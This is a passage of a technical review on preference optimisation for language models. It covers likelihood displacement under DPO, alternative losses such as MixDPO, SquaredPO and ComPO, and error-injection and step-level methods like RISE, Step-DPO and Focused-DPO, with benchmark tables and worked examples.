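Razin and colleagues also tried a likelihood term in their refusal experiment and compared it with filtering, which kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Both methods stopped the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. The pattern was similar with IPO, another preference loss.

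The likelihood term raised the average log-probability of the chosen responses by about 20 in Gemma and 29 in Llama. Filtering lowered it but produced more refusals than the likelihood term did. This is probably because both answers in some pairs complied with the harmful request, and the likelihood term trains the model to comply on those pairs. The filter removes most of them, because two answers of the same type tend to have a high CHES score. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

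Filtering also discarded nearly all the data, leaving 5% of the training set, or roughly 18 pairs. Results were similar with up to 15% of the pairs, but beyond that refusals fell again. Computing CHES scores for 60,000 pairs took Pang and colleagues 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes that training took. A similarity filter is of little use for a dataset that consists entirely of small corrections, since it would reject the pairs the developer wants to train on.

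### Keeping hard pairs but changing their loss

Pang and colleagues keep the hard pairs and train on them with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, uses UltraFeedback's quality ratings. If the ratings of the two responses differ by at least a threshold τ, the pair gets the DPO loss. Otherwise, it gets supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response only. Training starts with the pairs whose ratings differ most and ends with the fine-tuning stage. At the default τ of 0.5, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs count as hard.

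A pilot experiment motivated this design. Pang and colleagues ran plain DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty bands, and the results got worse as the rating gap narrowed. They then used AlpacaEval 2 to compare MixDPO with other remedies for displacement on Llama-3-8B. In this test, a judge model compares the trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

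| Training method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| Plain DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO with a constant likelihood term | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| DPOP | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| CHES filtering, 50% of pairs kept | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| CHES filtering, 90% of pairs kept | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

Likelihood terms and filtering both helped in the refusal experiment but did worse here than plain DPO. One reason may be that displacement is often harmless in general chat, as Razin and colleagues suspect. A remedy would then have drawbacks without fixing a problem. The two filters also kept far more than 15% of the data, the level at which filtering stopped working in the refusal experiment.

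Another possible explanation is the quality of the chosen responses. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback's chosen responses alone, its length-controlled win rate dropped to 0.3%, well below the starting model's. A likelihood term pulls the policy towards those same responses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead gathered several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and fine-tuned a Llama-3.1 model on the one that a reward model scored highest. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 35.8%. The models and judging set-ups differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the benefit of a likelihood term depends on the quality of the responses it promotes. Tuning may matter too, because Pang and colleagues tested several learning rates for MixDPO but report no search over λ for DPOP or over the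 weight of the likelihood term.

MixDPO's advantage is fragile. With τ = 1, its length-controlled win rate was 6.5%, below plain DPO, and with τ = 1.5 it was 3.8%, about the same as without preference training. Swapping the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth cut the win rate to 8.7%. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model, MixDPO won 16.6% of comparisons and plain DPO won 20.4%.

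A small rating gap also doesn't mean that two responses have similar text. In UltraFeedback, responses with closer ratings tended to be further apart according to an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. Pang and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suspect the embedding model is at fault. When they picked the hard pairs by embedding distance instead of ratings, the length-controlled win rate was 8.8%, again below plain DPO.

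The pens pair shows why the distinction matters. One answer is right and the other wrong, so a competent rater would score them very differently. MixDPO would then classify the pair as easy and apply the plain DPO loss, with all its risks for near-identical text.

### Changing the penalty

DPO inherits its KL penalty from reinforcement learning, and Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the problem to it. They consider a family of penalties called f-divergences. Let t be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. An f-divergence is the average of some function f(t) over the reference model's responses, and the KL divergence is the case f(t) = t log t. With another suitable f, the derivation of DPO gives the margin

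m = β · [ f′(t_w) − f′(t_l) ]

where f′ is the slope of f. For the KL divergence the slope is log t + 1. The ones cancel, which leaves plain DPO.

The slope of f must go to minus infinity as t approaches 0, or the derivation fails. To resist displacement, f must also have its minimum at t = 1 or higher. Pipano and colleagues derive this second condition by proving that the same loss also solves a problem with a much weaker penalty, one that covers only the responses in the dataset. In that problem, the policy can move probability to unseen responses without penalty. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward, the best policy lowers t for every response in the dataset to the minimum of f or below. For the KL divergence, the minimum is at t = 1/e, so both chosen and rejected responses end up with at most 37% of their original probability.

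Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1. This gives the DPO loss with each response's β divided by its t, so a response that loses probability gets a larger β. As a result, the loss pushes the rejected response's probability down far less. With β = 0.1 and an unchanged chosen response, the loss assigns a 90% probability to the recorded preference once the rejected response has dropped to about a tenth of its original probability, whereas plain DPO needs a drop by a factor of 3.5 billion.

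Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries using DPO and SquaredPO. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one pass over the data, but only 34.7% of the time after four. SquaredPO's win rate stayed close to 51% throughout. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO still made chosen responses less likely, but by less than DPO did.

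SquaredPO therefore prevented damage from long training but hardly improved on the starting model, though it was run with the usual DPO settings. The condition on f is necessary for resisting displacement, but Pipano and colleagues do not prove that it is sufficient. Their theory also describes the best possible policy rather than the course of training, so it does not cover the gradient overlap that makes near-identical pairs troublesome.

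### Testing random changes instead of following a gradient

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, do without the gradient of a preference loss on hard pairs. "Zeroth-order" means that the method learns from the outcomes of trial changes and computes no derivatives. Their method, ComPO, usually starts from a model that has had DPO on the easier pairs, and then processes the hard ones as follows:

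1. It makes 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the model's output layer, each starting from the same weights.
2. A change passes if it makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected response less probable.
3. It adds up the changes that passed, subtracts those that failed, and sets the smallest entries of the result to zero, which leaves about 1% of them.
4. It updates the model in that direction only if more than 20% of the changes passed.

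A direction fails the test if it lowers the probability of both responses, so the test selects against displacement. The final update combines many directions and could still lower the chosen response's probability, but it did not in Chen and colleagues' trials on two models. In one of them, the chosen response's log-probability rose from −46.76 to −46.73 while the rejected response's fell from −47.41 to −47.52.

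With only 100 hard pairs, ComPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.6% under plain DPO to 35.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 24.1% to 26.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Dropping the hard pairs without using ComPO made little difference. On Arena-Hard, the Mistral model's win rate fell from 14.4% to 10.5%, perhaps because its answers were shorter and that test does not correct for length.

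The method is slow, but it needs much less memory per GPU than DPO. On 30 GPUs, 600 random changes took about 50 seconds, so 1,600 changes for each of 100 pairs would take nearly four hours.

ComPO also does not define hard pairs by textual similarity. It counts a pair as hard if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by 3 or less. With the probabilities assumed in the previous section, the two answers in the pens example differ by about 4.7, so ComPO, like MixDPO, would by default leave this pair to plain DPO. A developer could still apply ComPO's random-change procedure to near-identical pairs, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on pairs selected for that similarity.

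### How different should the two responses be?

Researchers disagree about whether such pairs are worth using. Razin and colleagues recommend data with clearly distinct responses. Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on mathematics, with correct solutions as the chosen responses and wrong solutions of varying quality as the rejected ones. ChatGPT had scored the wrong solutions from −100 to 100. DPO did best with moderately bad solutions, and worse with very bad or nearly correct ones. Scores varied widely within each quality group, so the groups overlapped.

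*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2025), by Karel D'Oosterlinck and co-authors, argues for small differences between the chosen and rejected responses. They asked a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, to improve answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct with minimal changes, and used each revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. They then trained Llama on 32,000 of these pairs with an "anchored" loss, which specifies whether each response's own probability should rise or fall. Its score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult benchmark questions, rose by 7.65 points. A minimal revision can still rewrite whole sentences, so many of these pairs may differ in more than a few tokens.

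The choice of model can't explain the conflict, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse in the refusal experiment and improved with the revisions.

The loss explains part of the damage from near-identical pairs. In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term stopped the damage on the same pairs. D'Oosterlinck and co-authors likewise found that their anchored losses did better than the alternatives they tried. Results with plain DPO therefore don't show that similar pairs are harmful under every loss.

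The source of the data probably matters more. In most of the refusal pairs, neither answer corrected the other. In a contrastive revision, a stronger model improves the rejected response to produce the chosen one, which is better than what the policy would have written.

Pan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the quality of the chosen response matters. They built datasets that separately varied the chosen response's reward-model score and its gap to the rejected response's score. Improving the chosen responses at a similar gap raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points, but widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Much of the apparent benefit of distinct pairs may therefore exist because their chosen responses tend to be better. However, this gap is a difference in score, so like MixDPO's rating gap, it doesn't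 measure how much text two responses share.

In Liao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, plain DPO learned less from nearly correct rejected solutions than from moderately bad ones. The quality of the chosen responses does not explain this, since the chosen solutions were correct in every group. The researchers generated most of the wrong solutions by branching off partway through a correct one, so many pairs shared a long opening. The pairs with nearly correct solutions are the closest these experiments come to near-identical pairs with a real error.

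## How are predefined errors written into training pairs?

Sampling seldom produces a rejected solution with exactly one mistake. In error injection, a person or a model creates one by editing a predefined mistake into a correct response. The original becomes the chosen response and the edited copy becomes the rejected one, so the two can be nearly identical.

In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a method around this idea, called RISE (for "error-injected self-editing"), to target small mistakes in mathematics. They found that about 75% of Qwen2-7B-Instruct's failures on MATH, a benchmark of competition-level problems, came from a mistake inside a step that otherwise made sense, such as a miscalculation or a missing term.

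### Editing a mistake into a correct step

RISE builds its pairs from the model's own solutions to about 9,000 problems:

1. The model tries each problem five times. If at least one attempt reaches the right answer and at least one doesn't, RISE picks one of each at random. Together they form a full-solution pair.
2. For every step of the correct solution, RISE draws an error type at random, and the same model edits the step to introduce that error. The prompt contains the problem and the solution, and usually an instruction not to mention the mistake.
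3. A filter measures the edit distance between the two versions of a step and drops edits that change too much. An edit typically changes about ten tokens.
4. RISE keeps a random selection of the remaining edited steps, one per problem for Qwen2 models and three for Llama 3.1 models. Each edited step forms a pair with its original.

Xu and colleagues drew up five error types from mistakes in their models' solutions. Three kinds of edit produce them: replacing, swapping and deleting. To see all five, extend the pens problem. Another 5 pens lie on a desk, 2 of all the pens don't work, and the question asks how many do. The correct second step is "36 + 5 − 2 = 39 working pens", and the model might edit it in these ways:

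| Error type | Edit | Edited step |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical calculation | Replace | 36 + 5 − 2 = 38 working pens |
| Substitution of a number or symbol | Replace | 36 + 3 − 2 = 37 working pens |
| Omission of a term | Delete | 36 − 2 = 34 working pens |
| Calculation order | Swap | 36 + 2 − 5 = 33 working pens |
| Calculation symbol | Replace | 36 − 5 − 2 = 29 working pens |

The first step of the solution is "12 × 3 = 36 pens in the boxes". If RISE draws a numerical calculation error for this step, the model might replace 36 with 34, giving the near-identical pair from the earlier sections. The two texts differ by one character, so the pair easily passes the filter.

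If RISE draws a calculation-order error instead, the model might write "3 × 12 = 36 pens in the boxes", which is still correct. Xu and colleagues argue that any change to a number or symbol disrupts a correct solution, and they don't describe a separate check that the edited step is wrong. An edit that leaves the step correct would train the model against correct text.

### How the loss treats an edited step

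The RISE loss has three parts:

L = L_edit + L_full + λ · L_NLL

L_full is the plain DPO loss on full-solution pairs. L_edit compares only the two versions of the edited step, with the problem and the earlier steps as the prompt. Xu and colleagues took this form from the Step-DPO method. L_NLL is a likelihood term on the chosen text that applies only while the policy gives that text a lower probability than the reference model does.

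Ending each pair at the edited step prevents DPO from penalizing correct later steps. If the rest of the solution followed in both responses, DPO would lower the probability of those steps where they came after the mistake. Treating the earlier steps as part of the prompt changes nothing by itself, because DPO's updates on a shared opening cancel out.

RISE narrows the training data but still gives every token in the step a weight of 1, so in the pens pair DPO raises the probability of "pens in the boxes" after "36" and lowers it after "34". Likelihood displacement remains a risk, so Xu and colleagues added the likelihood term.

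The likelihood term is weak at first. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models use a β of 0.4 and give the term a weight, λ, of 0.05. By the rough calculation for the pens example in the previous sections, the weight would need to be about 0.17 at the start of training to stop the chosen step from losing probability. DPO's push weakens as the margin grows, and a weight of 0.05 becomes enough at a margin of about 1.7. The term made little difference to accuracy. Qwen2-7B scored 59.9% on MATH with it and 59.4% without it.

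Displacement does occur on such pairs. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) injected errors from a checklist into correct tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software. The correct and faulty calls differed by only a few tokens, and plain DPO lowered the log-probability of both.

### Most of the gain comes without injected errors

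Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with several parts of RISE removed or replaced. GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 52.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions only | 87.8% | 59.1% |
| DPO on full-solution pairs only | 88.3% | 58.2% |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0% | 58.1% |
| RISE, with an edit prompt that names no error type | 88.3% | 59.7% |
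| RISE | 88.4% | 59.9% |

RISE raised the MATH score by 7.7 points, although the paper's abstract gives 7.9. Ordinary sampled pairs alone raised it by 6.0 points, and adding the edited pairs raised it by another 1.7, or 85 more of the 5,000 test problems solved. The edited pairs alone raised the score by 5.9 points, but roughly 70% of that gain overlaps with the gain from the sampled pairs.

Fine-tuning on the correct solutions, with no rejected responses, gave 6.9 of the 7.7 points but weakened other abilities. On HumanEval, a programming test, the model's score fell from 43.9% to 31.1% with fine-tuning and rose to 47.5% with RISE. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the share of correctly filled cells fell from 21.5% to 12.5% with fine-tuning and rose to 23.2% with RISE. Plain DPO also avoided most of this damage, scoring 45.1% on HumanEval and 20.8% on ZebraLogic. For this model, rejected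 responses did more to protect other abilities than to improve mathematics, and they protected those abilities even without injected errors.

The gains were smaller on other models:

| Model | MATH before | Plain DPO | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.3% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 53.6% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.4% | 75.0% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 68.8% | not reported | 69.8% |
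| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 65.0% | not reported | 66.4% |

RISE and plain DPO performed almost equally on Qwen2.5-7B, the newer version of the model with the largest gain. Qwen2-72B solved four of the 30 problems on the much harder 2024 AIME both before and after training, and Llama-3.1-70B solved seven both times. Xu and colleagues suggest that small slips did not cause these failures, so removing slips could not help.

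These results date from 2024. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) tested Step-DPO, the source of RISE's loss for edited steps, on seven models and found limited and inconsistent gains. It did not test RISE's edited pairs, but its results give some reason to doubt that comparing single steps is reliably useful on its own.

### Does the choice of error matter?

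Listing the error types made very little difference in Xu and colleagues' own tests. Accuracy on MATH was 59.9% with the list and 59.7% when the prompt asked the model to introduce an error without naming a type. A random mix of types worked better than concentrating on one. Accuracy was 59.0% when calculation errors dominated, 58.7% when omissions did and 58.6% when substitution errors did, barely above the 58.2% from sampled pairs alone.

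Editing more steps did not always help. Qwen2-7B did best with one edited step per problem and Llama-3.1-8B with three, perhaps because Llama's solutions were about three steps longer. Sampling more attempts per problem brought more problems into training but lowered accuracy. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed the extra problems.

In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested predefined errors on a wider range of tasks, but they did not rerun RISE. They used a model to rewrite the good answers in UltraFeedback so that each contains a correctness error, a logic error or a hallucination (invented information). Most of their experiments use KTO, a preference loss that works with responses individually labeled good or bad, so it needs no pairs. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including on TruthfulQA, which tests whether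 models repeat common falsehoods.

| Injected errors | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 |
| No type named | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| Correctness | 54.7 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| Logic | 54.5 | 71.8 | 59.5 | 69.1 |
| Hallucination | 53.7 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
| Equal mix of the three | 56.5 | 75.4 | 60.2 | 70.2 |

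Naming an error type brought no benefit on MATH, as with RISE, but added 2 to 5 points on TruthfulQA, where hallucination errors helped most. A list of errors may therefore be more useful when a general request for a mistake would rarely produce the kind the test measures.

The number of errors also affected the results. Rao and colleagues asked for answers with a few errors, a moderate number, many, or almost nothing right. Answers with many errors gave the best average, 68.5, while almost entirely wrong answers left the average unchanged at 64.4. Answers with only a few errors, the closest to near-identical text, gave the highest MATH score of the four, 57.3, but lowered GSM8K from 72.5 to 64.4. These runs used KTO, so they provide little evidence about how DPO would perform with the same answers.

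When Rao and colleagues ran DPO on their mixed errors, the average score was 69.4, compared with 64.8 for DPO on UltraFeedback's original pairs. The injected errors worked better than UltraFeedback's rejected answers, which are sometimes as good as the chosen ones. Sampled solutions to mathematics problems don't have this defect, because the final answer shows which solution is wrong. This may explain why injection helped so much more here than in RISE.

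The benefit did not extend to every model. With the same method, Llama3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 36.2 to 55.0 on TruthfulQA but fell from 28.0 to 25.8 on MATH and from 75.1 to 72.2 on GSM8K.

### Flawed answers without an editor

A developer can control roughly where an answer goes wrong without choosing the mistake. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) cut off a correct solution after a random step and let the model continue at a raised temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4, because a constantly high temperature produced garbled text. They sample continuations until one ends in a wrong answer. The mistake must lie after the cut, but its exact position is unknown.

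The method assumes that the steps before the cut are correct. Lu and colleagues checked 369 steps from 87 solutions with correct final answers and found errors in only two. They mixed the new pairs with ordinary sampled ones, and compared the result with DPO on about the same number of ordinary pairs alone. The scores are for MATH:

| Model | Before | DPO, equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
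| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned by Lu and colleagues | 43.2% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 55.8% | 57.5% | 58.1% |

The advantage over DPO ranges from 0.3 to 2.2 points. For MathCoder, DPO scored 42.9% when trained on a smaller set of ordinary pairs, which reduces the advantage to 0.4 points.

Applying the loss only after the cut gives exactly the same loss as plain DPO on the full solutions, because the shared steps before the cut cancel. So the improvement, which Lu and colleagues attribute to this restriction, must come from the pairs themselves. Two solutions that share a correct opening differ only from the cut onward, whereas two independent solutions can also differ in wording and approach from the first line.

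Huang and colleagues create errors by altering the instruction instead of the answer. Their method, MuSC, is for instructions with several requirements, such as a request for a product description in French, under 100 words and without a price. The model splits the instruction into its requirements and drops 30% of them at random, but never the first, which usually defines the task. It then answers both the full and the reduced instruction. In training, both answers appear under the full instruction, and the answer to the reduced one is the rejected response. This rejected response reads like the model's normal writing but often misses one of the dropped requirements.

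Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues compared three ways of corrupting the instruction for the rejected answers: dropping requirements, reversing them, and substituting unrelated ones. On CFBench, which tests instructions with many requirements, the starting model met every requirement in 24% of cases. Dropping requirements raised this to 34%, while reversing or substituting them raised it to 28%. On AlpacaEval 2, dropping requirements raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.1% to 23.4%, but reversing them lowered it to 18.9%. After inspecting the data, they concluded that the more drastic changes produced answers too far from the original instruction.

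Unlike RISE, MuSC also weights tokens by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. For each position in the rejected answer, the weight is the entropy under the reduced instruction divided by the entropy under the full one, capped at 2. A token therefore gets a larger penalty where the missing requirements would have made the model more certain about the next token. For the chosen answer, the ratio is inverted.

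The weights seem to limit side effects. In one of the two training settings, Llama-3-8B's HumanEval score fell from 59.2% to 56.7% without them and rose to 62.2% with them. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the latter two scores differ by nine problems.

### Do injected errors resemble a model's own?

A rejected answer is most useful when it contains a mistake the model is likely to make. Suppose that after "12 × 3 =" the model assigns probabilities of 80% to "36", 19% to "38" and 1% to "34", and that training can adjust each logit separately. A DPO step raises the logit of "36" by 1 and lowers the rejected token's by 1. If the rejected answer contains "38", the probability of "38" falls to 3%. If it contains "34" instead, the probability of "38" falls only to 8%, because the logit of "36" still rises. An injected error can thus reduce mistakes that are not in the data, though less efficiently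 than training on those mistakes directly.

Xu and colleagues let each model edit its own solutions because they expect it to be better at finding the tokens that are both critical and prone to error, but they did not compare this with using another editor. Rao and colleagues made that comparison with Qwen2.5-7B. The model averaged 70.2 when trained with errors it had injected itself, 71.0 with errors from a 72-billion-parameter model of the same family, and 66.4 with errors from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The editor's skill seems to matter more than whether it is the model being trained.

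Even realistic injected errors may not teach a model to correct its own mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on worked multiplication and Sudoku solutions, a fifth of which contained injected errors. These solutions admitted each error and then gave the correct step. The multiplication errors were modelled on ones that similar models had made. For at least 95% of the models' own errors, 10,000 draws from the injector included the same wrong step.

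Yet the models mostly learned to recognise injected errors. In multiplication, Gemma-3-1B noticed 83% of injected errors but only 20% of those made by an ordinarily trained version of the model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B noticed 100% of injected errors and corrected 99%, but it noticed only 78% of the ordinarily trained version's errors and corrected 40%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters as well as its form. A model tends to fail at particular points in particular problems, while their injector, like RISE, put errors at random locations.

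This evidence is indirect because Wu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to correct existing mistakes, whereas RISE uses preference pairs to teach models not to make them. Their early attempts to have language models write the errors are closer to RISE, but the models often pointed out the mistake in the text or made implausible ones. RISE's prompts guard against the first problem, but its filter doesn't test whether an error is plausible.

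One way around the problem is to use real mistakes where possible. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trains models to find statements that two narratives share, that only one contains, or that contradict each other. It takes its rejected answers from the errors of a smaller model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, and writes a corrupted answer only when no suitable error is available. It also sets the proportions of omissions, false additions and replacements, because the real errors were unevenly distributed.

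### Errors missing from the list

To see which mistakes RISE removed, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o find and classify the first error in each wrong MATH solution. They checked 50 of its labels by hand and agreed with 46. Substitution errors and omissions became less frequent with RISE but not with plain DPO. Errors outside the five types, mostly misunderstandings of the problem or a concept, became more frequent after both kinds of training, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE.

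Part of that increase may come from how errors were counted. GPT-4o recorded only the first error in each solution, so a solution that now avoids an early slip can be counted for a later misunderstanding instead. The predefined list also leaves out a large share of mistakes. Errors outside it made up 29% of the total for Llama-3.1-8B and 34% for Ministral-8B on MATH, and 41% for Qwen2-7B on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems.

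A longer list of predefined errors would not easily cover misunderstandings of the problem, because a misunderstanding usually shapes the whole solution, and an edit of about ten tokens in one step can hardly imitate that. RISE trains the model on such errors mainly through the full-solution pairs, which contain whatever mistakes the model made when it tried the problem.

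## How can the loss be aimed at the faulty part of a program?

A developer must find a model's own mistake before aiming the loss at it, whereas the location of an injected error is already known. Aiming the loss at errors suits programs because developers can test whether a program works, and a single wrong character can break it. The approach began in mathematics, where written solutions divide naturally into steps.

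### Contrasting two versions of the next step

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) applies the DPO loss to a single step of a solution. The prompt is the problem together with the correct steps at the start of a wrong solution. The rejected response is the first wrong step, and the chosen response is a correct step that could replace it. The loss excludes everything after the wrong step. RISE reuses this loss for its edited steps.

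The pairs come from the model's own failures:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and Lai and colleagues keep the solutions with wrong final answers.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order and stops at the first wrong one.
3. The model continues several times from the last correct step. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen step.

The second stage takes the most work because someone has to read every wrong solution to find where it fails. A continuation can reach the right answer through a faulty step, so the chosen steps may need checking too. Lai and colleagues built about 10,000 pairs this way.

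The model can generate the corrected steps itself, and these worked better than GPT-4's corrections. On MATH, Step-DPO raised a fine-tuned Qwen2-7B from 54.8% to 55.8% with the model's own steps, but only to 55.1% with steps corrected by GPT-4. Plain DPO, also trained on 5,000 examples, reached 55.0%. The gap between the two methods was larger for a 72-billion-parameter model, which rose from 61.7% to 62.5% with plain DPO and to 64.1% with Step-DPO. As the previous section noted, a later test on seven models found less consistent gains.

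Sampling can replace the human reader in labeling steps. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) runs Step-DPO with labels from a process reward model, a network that scores individual steps. A step counts as correct if it is consistent with a right final answer across at least eight sampled completions. Checking a ten-step solution directly by this rule would take at least 80 completions. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) instead scores every step with such a model, so training does not depend only on the first wrong step.

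### Finding the fault with tests and shared text

Programs seldom come in numbered steps, but they can be run. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focused-DPO*, have the model write ten programs for each task, along with tests. The tests may themselves be wrong, so the method ranks programs and tests together. Take a function that counts working pens:

```python
def working_pens(boxes, per_box, broken):
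    total = boxes * per_box
    broken = min(broken, total)
    return total - broken
```

Suppose the model writes three programs and three tests. Programs A and B multiply correctly, while C is identical to A except that its second line has `boxes + per_box`. The last test expects the wrong answer.

| Test input | Expected result | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 12 boxes, 3 per box, 2 broken | 34 | A, B |
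| 2 boxes, 2 per box, 1 broken | 3 | A, B, C |
| 1 box, 3 per box, 0 broken | 4 (should be 3) | C |

Programs A, B and C each pass two tests, so counting passes does not rank them. The ranking method gives every program and test the same starting score and updates the scores in rounds. In each round, a program keeps part of its old score and gains from the scores of the tests it passes, while a test gains in the same way from the programs that pass it. If all scores start at 1 and each new score is half the old score plus half the sum of those other scores, every program has 1.5 after the first round, and the three tests have 1.5, 2 and 1. After the second round, A and B have 2.5 but C has 2.25, because no other program passes one of C's two tests.

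The tests that the top program passes then count as correct. Program C fails the first of these tests, so it counts as faulty. The procedure needs no outside model, but it relies on correct programs being common enough. If two of the three programs had added instead of multiplying, the ranking would have put a faulty program on top. Zhang and colleagues remove problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, which should limit such cases.

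The method locates the fault by matching the text that a correct and a faulty program share at the start and at the end, and treats what remains in between as the error-prone part. It prioritizes pairs with a large gap in rank and long shared text. In the data for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the average pair shares 78 tokens at the start and 34 at the end. The middle has 57 tokens in the correct program and 43 in the faulty one, so most of these pairs differ by much more than a single operator.

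Programs A and C are a simpler case:

| Part | Chosen (A) | Rejected (C) | Weight, chosen | Weight, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Everything up to `total = boxes` | Same | Cancels | Cancels |
| Middle | `*` | `+` | 2 | 2 |
| Ending | `per_box` and the last two lines | Same | 1 | 0 |

With A_mid and A_end for the log-ratios of the middle and the ending, the margin is

m = β · [ 2 · A_mid(chosen) + A_end(chosen) − 2 · A_mid(rejected) ]

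Focused-DPO leaves the rejected program's ending out of the loss, so it no longer penalises the correct last two lines after `+`. It still pushes up the probability of those lines in the chosen program, which in effect adds a small likelihood term.

### The evidence for error-prone points

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the middle of a program determines if it works by having Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct finish programs from different starting points. Given the shared opening and the correct middle, the model produced a working program 90.0% of the time. With the wrong middle, it did so 3.2% of the time, and ten attempts yielded at least one working program in 11.6% of cases. Before training, the model gave the correct and wrong middles roughly equal probability.

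The contrast is striking, but the method partly produces it. When two programs share the same opening and ending, only their middles can make one correct and the other incorrect, and a model that continues a program cannot go back and repair an earlier line. The result confirms that the model rarely compensates for the fault later, but it cannot show which of the 40 or 50 tokens in a typical middle are at fault.

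The benchmark gains are modest. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but about 748 tests for each instead of ten, and MBPP+ has 378 basic Python problems. Token-level DPO (TDPO) adds a KL constraint at each token.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 71.4% | 31.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct programs | 87.2% | 71.7% | 29.5% |
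| Plain DPO | 85.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Token-level DPO | 87.2% | 75.1% | 32.5% |
| Focused-DPO | 87.8% | 76.2% | 33.9% |

On HumanEval+, Focused-DPO solved one more problem than token-level DPO with one model, a difference that chance could explain. But it also led by one to five problems with the four other models that Zhang and colleagues trained. It beat plain DPO by three to seven problems across the five models.

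LiveCodeBench consists of competition-style problems. On its hardest level, Focused-DPO raised the score from 3.4% to 4.8%, which Zhang and colleagues report as a relative gain of 42.86%. That level has 270 problems, so the gain is about four more problems solved. Plain DPO lowered the score from 3.4% to 1.9%.

The results do not depend entirely on the model's own tests. When Zhang and colleagues used about 4,500 problems from CodeContests, a dataset that comes with test cases, Focused-DPO scored 86.0% on HumanEval+, compared with 84.7% for plain DPO.

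### Separating the weight from the missing ending

Focused-DPO makes two changes to the loss, and Zhang and colleagues tried each without the other:

| Weight on the middle | Ending of the rejected program | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | Kept | 85.4% | 74.3% |
| 2 | Kept | 86.6% | 74.9% |
| 1 | Dropped | 87.2% | 74.9% |
| 2 (Focused-DPO) | Dropped | 87.8% | 76.2% |
| 3 | Dropped | 87.2% | 75.7% |
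| 5 | Dropped | 76.8% | 68.8% |

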